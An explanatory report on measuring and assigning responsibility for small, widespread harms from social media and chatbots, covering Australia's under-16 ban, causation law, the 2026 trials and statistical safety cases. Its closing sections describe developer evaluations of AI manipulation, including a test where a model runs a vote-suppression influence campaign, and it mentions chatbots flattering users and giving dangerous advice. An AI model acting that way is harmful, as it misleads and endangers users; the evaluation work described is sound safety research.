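In May 2023, US Surgeon General Vivek Murthy issued an advisory that said the country could not conclude that social media was sufficiently safe for children and adolescents. Citing the college study, it said Facebook's arrival might have contributed to more than 300,000 new cases of depression across all American college students. That is roughly two extra cases per 100 among 15 million students.

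In December, a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, concluded that published research did not support the claim that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. The committee thought social media could both harm and help individual teenagers. It called on companies to give independent researchers access to relevant data.

Both conclusions can be correct. Murthy was asking whether anyone had shown that social media was safe, and the committee was asking whether anyone had shown that it caused harm. The answer to both questions is no when the effect is small and the evidence about it is imprecise.

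### Age limits before agreement

Australia acted while researchers still disagreed. Since 10 December 2025, platforms including TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube have had to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from having accounts. Children and parents face no penalties.

The online safety regulator, eSafety, is working with Stanford University's Social Media Lab to follow more than 4,000 children for over two years. Its *Early days, early insights* (2026) compares 803 children aged 10 to 15 shortly before or around the start of the limit and about three months later.

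| Measure | Before | Three months later |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Thought children without social media were missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Parents unaware of their child's recent social media use | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Sleep, self-esteem, psychological distress and wellbeing did not change significantly. Half of the children who still had accounts said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) describes a separate study of 408 adolescents, in which more than 85% of under-16s were still using restricted platforms. The researchers saw clear evidence of evasion, as 15% to 19% of adolescents reported using a fake account.

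eSafety is right that it is too early to judge the policy, and its survey was also too small to detect a plausible benefit. If a child's scores in the two surveys correlate at 0.7, then 803 children and eSafety's strict 1% significance threshold give 80% power only for an average change of about 0.09 SD. But account ownership fell by only ten percentage points. Even if losing an account improved a child's wellbeing by 0.1 SD, the average across all the children would rise by just 0.01 SD. Detecting that would take about 70,000 children.

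The evaluation also has no comparison group. The first survey took place near the end of the Australian school year and the second during term, which may explain why children reported doing more homework. The 12-month survey, due in November and December 2026, will at least fall in the same season as the first. Comparing under-16s with slightly older teenagers would help too, although the law also affects 16-year-olds whose younger friends have left a platform.

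Some of the children's comments illustrate the network problem. One child missed posting on Instagram because friends still had it, and thought it unfair to lose out for following the rules. Another felt less left out because more friends no longer had social media. A law that removes only some accounts may therefore have a different kind of effect, not just a smaller one, than a law that removes nearly all of them.

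Britain plans to follow Australia in banning social media for under-16s. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced in June that the government expected to bring the measures to Parliament before Christmas and put them into force in spring 2027 (*Social media to be banned for under-16s in landmark government move*, 2026). The measures would also restrict livestreaming and contact with strangers, and set a minimum age of 18 for romantic companion chatbots. Child-safety charities warned that a blanket ban could backfire (Constantin, *UK under-16 social media ban*, 2026). Other research suggests that parents, schools and the age at which children start using social media may matter as much as restricting access (Gilbert, *Delaying children’s first use of social media may protect mental health*, 2026).

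France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye are considering similar laws. If the laws took effect at different times, researchers could compare countries, but with so few countries they could detect only fairly large effects. Britain has decided to introduce several restrictions together, so it would be hard to tell which of them had worked.

### What the two sides disagreed about

Little of the dispute is about the numbers themselves. Critics of the 0.4% study got the same results when they repeated its original analysis. Some arguments are about what a study did, which anyone with the paper can check. For example, critics accused Przybylski and his colleague Matti Vuorre of diluting evidence of recent harm by combining results from different years, and Przybylski and Vuorre (2025) replied that they had not done so.

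The dispute is also about how large an effect has to be before it matters, which more data won't resolve. Simply Psychology's *Time Spent on Social Media & Adolescent Mental Health Problems* describes a meta-analysis of 46 studies that found consistently small associations and no evidence of a "clinically relevant" link. Dolan (2026), in *Massive analysis of longitudinal data*, reports on a review that consistently linked heavier use to depression and other problems. A small but consistent association would fit both descriptions. Comparing social media with potatoes or the polio vaccine doesn't settle the question, because neither comparison establishes how much harm would justify a law.

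eSafety notes that even small effects can be meaningful when they reach large numbers of children. Policymakers who apply this reasoning to a law's benefits also have to apply it to the law's drawbacks, such as children losing contact with friends, and to the harm from social media that the law is meant to prevent.

Company data could have settled some of the factual questions. Most surveys ask teenagers to estimate their own use, and many teenagers estimate it badly. Suppose their estimates have a correlation of 0.5 with their real use, and the errors are unrelated to wellbeing. A measured correlation of 0.06 would then mean a true one of about 0.13, and real use would explain about 1.6% of the variation in wellbeing, four times the 0.4% that Orben and Przybylski found. But if unhappy teenagers tend to overestimate their use, the true correlation could be smaller than the measured one. Platforms'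 records of actual use would show whether the surveys understate or overstate the correlation.

Those records would also show what teenagers saw and when. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre in 2019 pointed out that the 0.4% study measured only how long people used technology, so schoolwork during the day counted the same as scrolling through social media at night. In the college study, researchers could have used Facebook's membership lists to separate the effect on students who joined from the effect on those who didn't. In Australia, platforms have a record of when they closed each account, and with consent, researchers could match those dates to health records.

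Companies could also randomly assign features, such as late-night notifications or endless scrolling, to whole schools or towns and measure wellbeing over several months. But no platform has records of teenagers growing up where none of their friends use it.

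## Courts: tracing diffuse harm to one provider among many

While researchers argued over correlations, thousands of young Americans and their families sued social media companies. A court has to decide whether one company's product harmed one person. The claimant usually has to prove both general causation, meaning that the product can cause this kind of harm, and specific causation, meaning that it caused the harm in her case.

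### Proving that a product can do harm

Judge Carolyn Kuhl oversees more than 3,000 of these lawsuits in California. In Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2025), she ruled on whether jurors could hear the claimants' scientific experts. She wrote that an expert on general causation need only offer evidence that a product can cause a type of harm in the population or part of it. The expert doesn't have to tie the harm to one platform or rule out other causes.

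One of the experts was Jean Twenge, a critic of the study that attributed at most 0.4% of the variation in teenagers' wellbeing to technology. The companies argued that she hadn't properly explained why the study didn't change her mind. In her report, Twenge pointed out that the study itself had found a correlation of −0.056 between hours on social media and wellbeing. Kuhl let her testify and left the companies to challenge her in cross-examination, so jurors could hear a dispute that researchers had not settled. In parallel federal cases, another judge barred the companies' experts from testifying that social media isn't harmful to children, according to Daily Journal's *Defense experts barred in federal social media addiction trial* (2026).

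Courts reject some weak evidence. Kuhl discussed an earlier California case about a diabetes drug. A large clinical trial had unexpectedly found more hospital admissions for heart failure, but its researchers warned that this might be a false positive because they had tested many outcomes. The claimants' expert admitted that the result could be due to chance but still relied on that one trial, and the court excluded his testimony. A claimant who relied on a single "significant" chatbot study could have the same problem.

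### The probability of causation

Statistics can also bear on specific causation. Levin's formula gives the share of cases that are extra. If everyone in a group used the product, and nothing distinguishes the extra cases from the others, that share is also the chance that any one case is extra. With RR as the relative risk, the formula then reduces to:

probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR

For the invented chatbot this is about 1%.

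Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely than not to be true. The formula gives a probability above 50% only if the relative risk is above 2, so many American courts have required a doubled risk. Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks* lists several examples, including a 2001 New York decision that excluded an expert's opinion on causation. Under this rule, none of the 20,000 could win on statistics alone, because the chatbot would have to raise the yearly risk from 2.00% to more than 4.00%.

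The rule also treats similar developers very differently. With a relative risk of 1.9, the chatbot would cause 1.8 million extra cases and its developer would owe nothing. With a relative risk of 2.1, it would cause 2.2 million extra cases, but all 4.2 million people with the bad outcome could win their lawsuits.

The result depends heavily on which group the court considers. If all 20,000 extra cases came from one million vulnerable users, their risk would rise from 2% to 4%. The probability of causation would be exactly 50%, and everyone in that group with the bad outcome would narrowly lose. If the extra cases came from 900,000 users, the probability would be 53%. All 38,000 people in that group with the bad outcome could win, including 18,000 who would have had it anyway.

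Lawyers can easily confuse the probability that a product caused a particular case of harm with statistical significance. *Too Many Probabilities* (Barnes, 2001) describes a tempting comparison between the 49% chance of error allowed in law and the 5% allowed in science, but the 5% applies to whether the product has any effect, not whether it caused a particular case. A huge trial could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a chatbot raises risk by 1%, and the probability that it caused any particular case would still be about 1%.

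### Why 1% may be too low

The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins showed in the late 1980s that the formula can understate the probability of causation because it counts only the net number of extra cases. It misses cases that the exposure brought forward but that would have happened later anyway. Suppose the chatbot causes 20,000 extra cases and also brings forward another 500,000 by a few months within the same year. The yearly total is still 2,020,000 and the relative risk is still 1.01, but the chatbot contributed to 520,000 cases, or 26% of the total.

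The formula also misses harm that the chatbot offsets by protecting other people. If the chatbot caused 50,000 cases and prevented 30,000, the probability would be 2.5%, not the formula's 1%. The two risks are even consistent with the chatbot having caused every case.

*Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose* (Greenland, 1999) says that one of the most common errors expert witnesses make is to treat the formula's result as the probability of causation without qualification, and that judges and legislators had adopted the error. *Epidemiological evidence in proof of specific causation* likewise argues that a claimant doesn't need a relative risk above 2, except under restrictive biological assumptions that nobody has shown to hold. This is a good objection to strictly requiring a doubled risk, but it doesn't help a claimant much on its own, because she has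 to show that the probability is above 50%, and a range from 1% to 100% doesn't do that.

Some courts are more flexible. In a 2024 California case that Kuhl relied on, a railway worker had died of lymphoma after years of breathing diesel exhaust. An expert estimated that exposure like his would cause 2,864 to 3,875 extra cancers per million people. Roughly four in ten Americans develop cancer in their lifetime, so this is a relative risk of about 1.01 for cancer overall, although the figure for lymphoma could be higher. The expert still concluded that the exhaust was more likely than not a cause of the worker's lymphoma. The appeals court ruled that the trial judge should have let the expert testify, but it didn't decide whether he was right.

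A claimant may also have evidence about her own case. If a transcript shows that a chatbot told her to take a second dose of a painkiller two hours too early, and she did so and ended up in hospital, the relative risk across all users hardly matters. Some of the 20,000 might win this way. Someone whose judgment had shifted slightly over hundreds of conversations would have no such transcript. If the only result was a different opinion about a sugar tax, she would probably have no injury that a court could compensate.

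### When courts have relaxed the rules

American courts made an exception for DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors gave to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. The drug caused cancer in some of their daughters many years later. About 200 companies had sold DES, generally made to the same formula, and few daughters could find out which company's pills their mothers had taken.

In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court allowed a daughter to sue without identifying the manufacturer, as long as she sued companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each company had to pay a share of the damages equal to its market share, unless it could prove that it hadn't made the pills in question. The court expected that, over many cases, each company would pay for roughly the harm it had caused.

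New York's highest court went further in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989). It divided liability by national market share and made a company pay even if it could prove that the mother had taken another company's pills. The court wanted each company to pay for the risk it had created for the public. The remaining manufacturers did not have to cover the shares of those that no longer existed.

Other states refused to follow. In 1986, Iowa's supreme court objected to making companies pay for injuries that nobody had shown they caused, and thought legislators should decide whether to make such a change. The Illinois court declined in 1990, partly because it doubted that reliable market-share figures existed.

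British courts had a similar problem with mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Several employers had negligently exposed the same workers, and scientists couldn't tell whose asbestos had triggered the disease. In *Fairchild* (2002), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, required a worker to show only that an employer had materially increased his risk. *Barker v Corus* (2006) limited each employer's liability to its share of the total risk, judged mainly by how long and how heavily it had exposed the worker. Within three months, Parliament reversed *Barker* for mesothelioma, so a worker could again recover full damages from any liable employer. In 2011 the UK Supreme Court applied *Fairchild* to a woman whose employer had raised her risk by only 18%, which implies about a 15% chance that the employer's asbestos caused her disease.

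Judges have tried to keep this exception narrow. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's delay in diagnosing cancer had cut a patient's estimated chance of survival from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords refused to compensate him for the lost chance, partly because doing so would have transformed medical negligence law. In *Clements v Clements* (2012), Canada's Supreme Court allowed claims based on increased risk only if several wrongdoers had been negligent and the claimant would not have been harmed if they had all taken reasonable care.

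The American Law Institute (2005), which drafts influential summaries of American law, proposed a similar condition for making defendants disprove causation. The claimant must sue everyone who exposed her to the risk and prove that at least one of them caused her harm.

The invented chatbot's users couldn't meet this condition. The DES daughters and asbestos workers generally knew what had made them ill but not whose product was responsible. For a user with the bad outcome, the simple formula gives about a 99% chance that no chatbot caused it, and dividing liability among providers doesn't change that.

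A court could instead award damages in proportion to the probability of causation. If full compensation were $10,000, each of the 2,020,000 people with the bad outcome would receive about $99. The developer would pay $200 million, the correct total for the 20,000 cases it caused. But the people it harmed would get only about 1% of their losses, and nearly all the money would go to people it hadn't harmed. A separate lawsuit for $99 would also not be worth bringing.

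### Dividing liability among chatbots

Even if a court could overcome the 1% problem, dividing liability by market share would work badly for chatbots. DES pills were nearly interchangeable, but chatbots differ in how often they flatter users or give wrong answers, and each chatbot changes from version to version. If only one version had a harmful tendency, the company's market share while it offered other versions would be irrelevant.

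In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court refused to apply market-share liability to handguns. It gave three reasons, all of which also apply to chatbots: guns are not identical, manufacturers marketed them differently, and a claimant can often identify the manufacturer.

There is also no agreed way to measure a chatbot's share, and even user counts are open to dispute. Suppose the 100 million users and 20,000 extra cases in the invented example were spread across three providers. Some people use more than one provider, so the providers report 120 million users in total. Provider C runs a companion chatbot with few users, who talk to it a great deal.

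| | Provider A | Provider B | Provider C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 60 million | 50 million | 10 million |
| Conversations a year | 4 billion | 10 billion | 6 billion |
| Extra cases per million conversations | 1.5 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Share of liability by users | 50% | 42% | 8% |
| Share of liability by conversations | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Share of the harm actually caused | 30% | 10% | 60% |

At $10,000 per case, C caused $120 million of harm but would pay only about $17 million if the court counted users and $60 million if it counted conversations. B would overpay under either method. Counting conversations measures exposure better than counting users, but it still assumes that every conversation is equally risky. To divide liability by actual harm, a court would need to know how many extra cases each chatbot caused, which is hard to measure.

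Unlike the DES daughters, claimants against chatbot companies may have logs showing which chatbots they used, when and for how long. If a claimant used only one, the court wouldn't need market shares. If she had 150 conversations with A's chatbot and 50 with C's, the court could at least start from her own exposure. By the table's figures, A would account for 75% of her conversations but only about 69% of her added risk, because conversations with C's chatbot are more dangerous. But the records may be incomplete if she deleted her chats, and someone who used another company's app may not know which model it ran on.

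### The social media trials of 2026

So far only one jury has reached a verdict in the California cases. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M., said features such as infinite scroll and autoplay had made her use social media compulsively and damaged her mental health. Meta argued that her problems had other causes and often pointed to her turbulent home life, according to PBS's *Instagram and YouTube found liable in landmark social media addiction trial*.

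K.G.M. didn't have to show that social media was the only cause, or even the main one. On the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for YouTube, jurors had to answer whether the company's negligence was "a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M." They did not have to give a probability or a relative risk. In March 2026 the jury answered yes for both YouTube and Meta. The vote was 10 to 2 on negligence and harm and 9 to 3 on damages and how to divide them, according to Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design*. California requires at least nine of 12 jurors to agree on a civil verdict.

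*California State Court Jury Find Meta and Google Liable for Teen Addiction* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026) reports that the jury awarded $3 million in compensation and assigned 70% of it to Meta and 30% to Google, which owns YouTube. According to MLex, the jury also awarded $3 million in punitive damages, split the same way. Jurors can evidently divide responsibility between two platforms without an agreed way to measure each one's share, but a verdict doesn't explain how they chose the percentages, so it gives later courts no method to follow.

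Kuhl refused the companies a new trial in June, according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026), and Meta has appealed. Daily Journal's *Alternative cause evidence allowed in social media addiction trial* (2026) reports that she has also allowed defendants in later cases to present evidence of other possible causes, such as sexual assault.

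The later test cases have not produced verdicts. According to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026), the next two teenagers chosen for trial settled or dropped their claims, and the first school district chosen settled with all the companies. *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026) reports that two more teenagers had settled with every defendant by early November. The law professor Eric Goldman told Bansal that test cases are a kind of statistical sampling, which fails if the parties can opt out of the sample. Another law professor, Gregory Dickinson, thought the companies had decent defences on causation but were settling even cases they might win, to avoid the risk of an enormous verdict. The settlements are therefore better evidence of how companies expect juries to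 behave than of whether social media caused the harm.

### Claims against AI companies

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight more states followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either assisted with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI, which also faces more than a dozen private lawsuits, says it has built strong protections for young users.

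The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes some claims easier to prove. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly covers software, including AI systems. A substantial update can count as a new product, so the directive could apply to a chatbot launched earlier. Claimants can seek compensation for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, but not for a changed opinion or ordinary loneliness.

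The claimant still has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but the directive gives her some help:

- If she presents a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If she proves a defect, and her harm is of a kind typically consistent with it, the court presumes that the defect caused the harm.
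- If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect, causation or both, but she must show that what it presumes is likely.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. The directive would help someone with a clear transcript of bad advice, because she wouldn't have to explain how the model works. It offers much less to someone with a 1% chance that the chatbot caused her illness. She could hardly show that causation was likely, and if a court presumed it anyway, the company could reply that about 99% of such cases would have happened without its product. If courts accepted the presumption for everybody and the company couldn't rebut it, it would pay for 2,020,000 cases, 101 times as many as it had caused.

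It is also unclear whether a wrong answer makes a chatbot a defective product. The directive covers software but not information as such. In a 2021 case under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice held that printing dangerous health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. A claimant would probably argue that the fault lay in the software that generated the answer, and courts have not yet decided that question.

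### Penalties, levies and funds

A government can sue a company without proving which individuals fell ill. State attorneys general usually rely on consumer protection law, which may require them to show only that a company misled the public or treated it unfairly. They still need specific evidence. In the states' case against Meta, *In re: Social Media Adolescent Addiction*, the judge noted that neither side had identified the statements behind the deception claims and ordered the states to do so before trial.

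That trial was in its second week in August 2026 when Meta settled with 48 states, according to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026). Meta agreed to change how its platforms work and to pay up to $18 billion, or $17.1 billion by Bansal's account. New Mexico had already won a separate case, in which a jury found thousands of violations and each counted towards a $375 million penalty. The judge later ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to address harm to young people, and to limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month. (A New Mexico penalty of $25 billion in October concerned privacy and hate speech, not mental health.)

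Public enforcement works better than individual lawsuits for small, widespread effects, because a change to the product protects every user, including those who could never prove they were harmed. But a penalty based on the number of violations may bear little relation to the amount of harm. For example, a company that caused 20,000 cases of harm without misleading anybody might pay nothing.

A levy could charge companies for the harm itself. At $10,000 per case, the invented chatbot's harm would total $200 million, or one cent per conversation. If the three providers in the table all paid that rate, B would pay $100 million for $20 million of harm, and C would pay $60 million for $120 million. C would pay no less if it made its chatbot safer, so a levy would give companies a reason to reduce harm only if the rate varied with each product's measured risk.

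Governments already use levies to pay for compensation. Britain charges insurers according to their market share to support mesothelioma patients who can't trace a liable employer or its insurer. The United States taxes each dose of certain vaccines and presumes causation if a listed injury follows within a set time. These schemes can identify whom to pay because mesothelioma rarely has another cause and a vaccine injury may follow soon after the dose. The invented chatbot's bad outcome has other common causes and doesn't closely follow use of the chatbot.

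The British nuclear industry's compensation scheme deals with a problem closer to this one, since radiation causes cancers that also occur without it. The scheme pays workers part of the compensation when the probability of causation is at least 20%, and the full amount from 50%. At a probability of 1%, all 2,020,000 people in the invented example would still get nothing. A fund for harm this diffuse could pay for medical care or prevention that helped everyone at risk, or for trials large enough to show what rate each provider should pay.

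## How a risk argument could bound the total effect

Courts and levies mostly deal with harm after it happens, but a developer or regulator would want to know the most harm a chatbot could plausibly do before it is released. Nobody can observe this harm case by case, but researchers can try to put an upper limit on the total and compare it with the most harm a decision-maker will accept. That comparison would be the core of a safety case for small, widespread effects.

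### Building the argument

The first step is to name an outcome and a comparison. A testable claim would be that the chatbot causes fewer than 5,000 extra hospital admissions of a certain kind per year, compared with what its users would have done without it. "The chatbot is not bad for people's health" is too vague to test. Choosing the wrong comparison could be expensive. Tappin notes that companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of global turnover for breaching the European Union's ban on manipulative AI, even if they didn't intend to manipulate anybody.

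The second step is to set an aggregate harm limit, here 5,000 extra cases a year, before anyone sees the results.

The third step is to put an upper confidence limit on the effect. A best guess won't do, because a best guess of zero is still zero when multiplied by 100 million users, however poor the study was. Suppose a year-long trial of the invented chatbot has 10,000 people per group, and exactly 2.00% of each group has the bad outcome:

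standard error = √(2 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 10,000) = 0.198 percentage points

one-sided 95% upper limit = 1.645 × 0.198 = 0.326 points

0.326% × 100 million users = about 326,000 extra cases a year

A clean null result therefore does not bound the total tightly enough to be useful. The trial found no difference between the groups, but the total harm could still be as high as 65 times the harm limit. If the chatbot group had happened to do 0.2 points worse, the researchers would still have reported "no significant effect", but the upper limit on the total would have been about 526,000 cases.

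The remaining steps allow for things the trial didn't measure. The figures in this table are invented, but none of them is extreme:

| Step | Assumption | Extra cases a year still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Upper confidence limit | 0.326 points for each of 100 million users | 326,000 |
| Highest plausible exposure | There may be 130 million users, because counts are uncertain and the product is growing | 423,000 |
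| Accumulation | Weekly retention is 0.98, so the average effect in the first year is only 39% of its eventual level | 1.09 million |
| Vulnerable minority | The trial excluded the most vulnerable 2% of users, and the effect on them may be ten times as large | 1.29 million |
| Spillover | There is one extra case among non-users for every four among users | 1.61 million |

The final figure is more than 320 times the limit. The allowance for spillover could easily be too small, since Bond and colleagues attributed more than four times as many extra votes to spillover among friends as to the direct effect of Facebook's message.

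An allowance should cover only what the trial missed. If the trial had recruited a representative sample of users, its average would already include the vulnerable minority, and adding an allowance for them would count them twice. The developer would still need to check separately that no small group faces a severe risk.

Using a pessimistic figure at every step also makes the result more cautious than it looks. If five independent factors were equally uncertain in proportion to their size, and each were set at its 95% upper limit, the chance that the true total exceeded their product would be less than one in 8,000. A developer could instead draw each factor at random from its plausible range, multiply them, repeat this thousands of times, and use the total that only 5% of the results exceed. That would reduce the 1.61 million, but this safety case would still fail because the uncertainty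 from the trial alone is far too large.

### What could lower the bound

A larger randomised release is the most direct way to lower the bound, but the bound falls only with the square root of the sample size. With a million people per group and no observed difference, the bound would be about 33,000 cases before any allowances. Lowering it to 5,000 would take about 42 million people per group.

At that scale, a developer would almost certainly compare a new version of the chatbot with the old one. This adds the assumption that the old version was acceptable. If each of ten successive versions caused 4,000 more cases than the one before, every comparison would be within the limit, but the tenth version would cause 40,000 more cases than the original. Drug researchers use the term "biocreep" for a similar problem, in which each new drug is allowed to be slightly worse than the last. A developer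 could avoid this by comparing every version with the same early one, for as long as it could keep that version running.

Another option is to measure something closer to the cause, such as how often the chatbot flatters users or gives dangerous advice. Suppose reviewers check three million randomly chosen conversations and find no dangerous advice. By the rule of three, the true rate is at most about one in a million, or 20,000 of the year's 20 billion conversations. If at most one in five of those leads to an extra case, the total is at most 4,000, which is within the limit.

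Reviewing three million conversations, with AI doing most of the reading, is much easier than running a trial with 42 million people per group. But the calculation assumes that the reviewers recognise all dangerous advice. If they miss half of it, the bound doubles to 8,000. It also assumes that dangerous advice is the only way the chatbot causes the bad outcome. If late-night conversations made people ill by keeping them awake, reviewers could read every transcript and find nothing wrong. Medicine has had this problem with indirect measures too, as when clofibrate lowered cholesterol but apparently didn't reduce deaths.

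Developers could also use evidence about similar exposures, such as search engines and earlier chatbots. Suppose the effects of similar products on this outcome average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.01 percentage points. If we assume the new chatbot's effect comes from the same distribution, combining this evidence with the trial of 10,000 people per group gives an upper limit of about 0.016 points, or 16,400 cases. That is far below 326,000, but the trial lowered the limit by only about 20 cases. The limit is also too low, because the invented chatbot really causes 20,000 cases. An effect of 0.02 points would be unusual among the earlier products but not impossible, and a new chatbot may differ from them in a way that changes its effect on this outcome.

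Monitoring instead limits how long harm continues. A developer could keep one million randomly chosen users on an earlier version known to be safe and give the new version to the other 99 million. It would commit in advance to withdrawing the new version if those users did worse than the first group by a stated amount. A comparison over one year would have a standard error of about 0.014 points.

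| Trigger for withdrawal | Chance of withdrawing the invented chatbot after a year | Chance of withdrawing a harmless one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.023 points worse | 41% | 5% |
| 0.005 points worse | 86% | 36% |

Even when the trigger works, a year of harm has already happened. Checking every month would catch a large effect sooner, but it would produce more false alarms unless the developer used a stricter threshold. Monitoring also assumes that someone can link users to their hospital records and that the company will withdraw a popular product. An independent body with the power to order a withdrawal would make the second assumption more believable.

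None of these methods is enough on its own for the hypothetical chatbot, but they could support one another, because a flaw that misleads people reviewing transcripts may not affect a comparison of hospital records. A sensible safety case might get its bound mainly from model behaviour, then use a large randomised release to check whether the assumed link between behaviour and harm is badly wrong.

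### One limit for many providers

In the earlier example, ten chatbots each have 10 million users and raise the yearly risk by 0.02 points. Suppose society will accept 5,000 extra cases a year from all ten together. Each provider runs a trial on all its users, half of them without the chatbot, and its estimate happens to equal the true effect. The upper limit from each trial is then about 0.035 points, or 3,500 cases. Each company can correctly show that its chatbot causes fewer than 5,000 extra cases, but the ten together cause 20,000.

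Dividing the limit among ten providers gives each 500 cases, but a trial of 10 million people can't show that a chatbot causes so few. Even if the measured difference were zero, the upper limit would be about 1,460 cases, and adding up ten such limits gives 14,600. If the providers pooled their data, much of the random error would cancel, and the combined upper limit would be about 4,600. They would have to measure the same outcome in the same way, and any bias they shared would remain.

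Companies that build a chatbot into their own services could not run a useful test, because a company with 10,000 customers, for example, would be allowed only half a case a year. The model's developer would have to include these customers when estimating exposure, and each company would have to report how it had changed the model's instructions and how many people used its service. The developer and each company would also need to agree on who counts each conversation, so that they don't both count it or both leave it out.

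Some harm may come only from a person's combined use of several providers' chatbots. If harm began only above 500 conversations a year, a person who had 200 with each of three companies' chatbots would be over the threshold, but no company could tell from its own records. Radiation regulators face a similar problem when several sources expose the same person, so they set the constraint for each source below the limit on a person's total exposure.

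Developers usually judge a release by the risk it adds, which makes it harder for them to share a limit. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which sets out how the company handles severe risks from its models, defines dangerous capabilities by the harm they would add to a world without generative AI. But when the company decides whether a deployment is acceptable, it also considers which other models are publicly available. It reasons that if those models are just as capable and have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk.

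This reasoning is sound for a single release, since users denied one chatbot can often switch to another. But if ten providers all rely on it, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own product would prevent few cases, and none counts as responsible for the 20,000 cases. To share a limit, providers therefore need to compare against the same scenario, such as all of them removing the harmful tendency at once. Google DeepMind acknowledges part of the problem, saying that some safeguards will protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

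A regulator could divide the limit among providers by their number of users or conversations, or sell permits that providers could trade, as some governments do for air pollution. Trading would reward providers with safer chatbots, but only if the regulator could measure the harm each provider caused.

### What developers do now

The largest developers have treated persuasion and manipulation as a possible severe risk, though not consistently. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing the most serious risks from its models, tracked persuasion as one of four categories and graded it from low to critical. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025 and said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

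In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected that persuasion was no longer even a research category. Fortune (2025) quoted one critic who called the change a mistake because language models were becoming so persuasive, and a safety researcher who found it reasonable. The researcher said persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and more ambiguous than, for example, help with biological weapons. He was probably right that it is hard to test before release, at least for small effects, which makes it more important to plan what to measure afterwards.

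OpenAI has since covered manipulation again in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework has three risk tiers each for cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. It has none for harmful manipulation, where OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than testing before release.

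Two other parts of the document resemble steps in the bounding argument. OpenAI records why it considers a risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions might invalidate that justification. A trigger for withdrawal could be one of those conditions. The company also says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a capability threshold because it couldn't rule this out. Using an upper confidence limit follows the same reasoning.

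However, its definition of severe harm gives only two figures, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses "arising from a single incident". Even if all 20,000 of the invented chatbot's extra cases were deaths, they would be spread over a year and 100 million people, and no single incident would cause close to 50 deaths.

Google DeepMind has defined a critical level for harmful manipulation, which it calls exploratory. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, with additional harm expected "at severe scale". Google DeepMind doesn't specify how many people that means, but it treats large public deployments as riskier than small private ones. The word "substantially" seems to exclude a slight effect on each of a billion people. Google DeepMind also argues that expensive measures to prevent theft of such a model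 are less justified, because harm from manipulation would develop relatively slowly and society could defend itself. Slow harm leaves more time to respond only if somebody notices it.

Google DeepMind has begun to measure some of what a bound would require. Its experiments (Google DeepMind, 2026) separate a model's propensity to manipulate (how often it tries) from its efficacy (how well it succeeds). Researchers randomly assigned participants to a baseline without AI or to models with explicit or less explicit steering, then measured their attitudes and behaviour. Multiplying propensity by efficacy and by the number of relevant conversations would give a rough estimate of the effect across the population. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section of about 15 pages on harmful manipulation, covering threat models, an assessment against the critical level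 and independent outside testing.

Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists harmful manipulation among the risks covered by its Frontier Compliance Framework. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July provides for risk reports and external review of them. These reports would be a natural place to publish a bounding argument, which the external reviewers could then check.

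One of Anthropic's manipulation tests measures whether a model can run an influence campaign on its own. *Agentic Influence Campaigns* explains that the model gets tools for a simulated social media platform with moderators and opponents, and tries to carry out tasks such as suppressing votes. Testers use a version with less safety training to find out what the model can do. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the model's abilities and safety, Anthropic says this version scored in the range associated with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. The company adds that the test appears saturated, meaning that models now score too close to the top for it to distinguish between them.

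Other tests cover ordinary behaviour. One system card from Anthropic includes evaluations of political even-handedness, election integrity, and conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic introduced multi-turn election tests for Claude Opus 5, and the model gave fewer failed and borderline responses than Opus 4.8.

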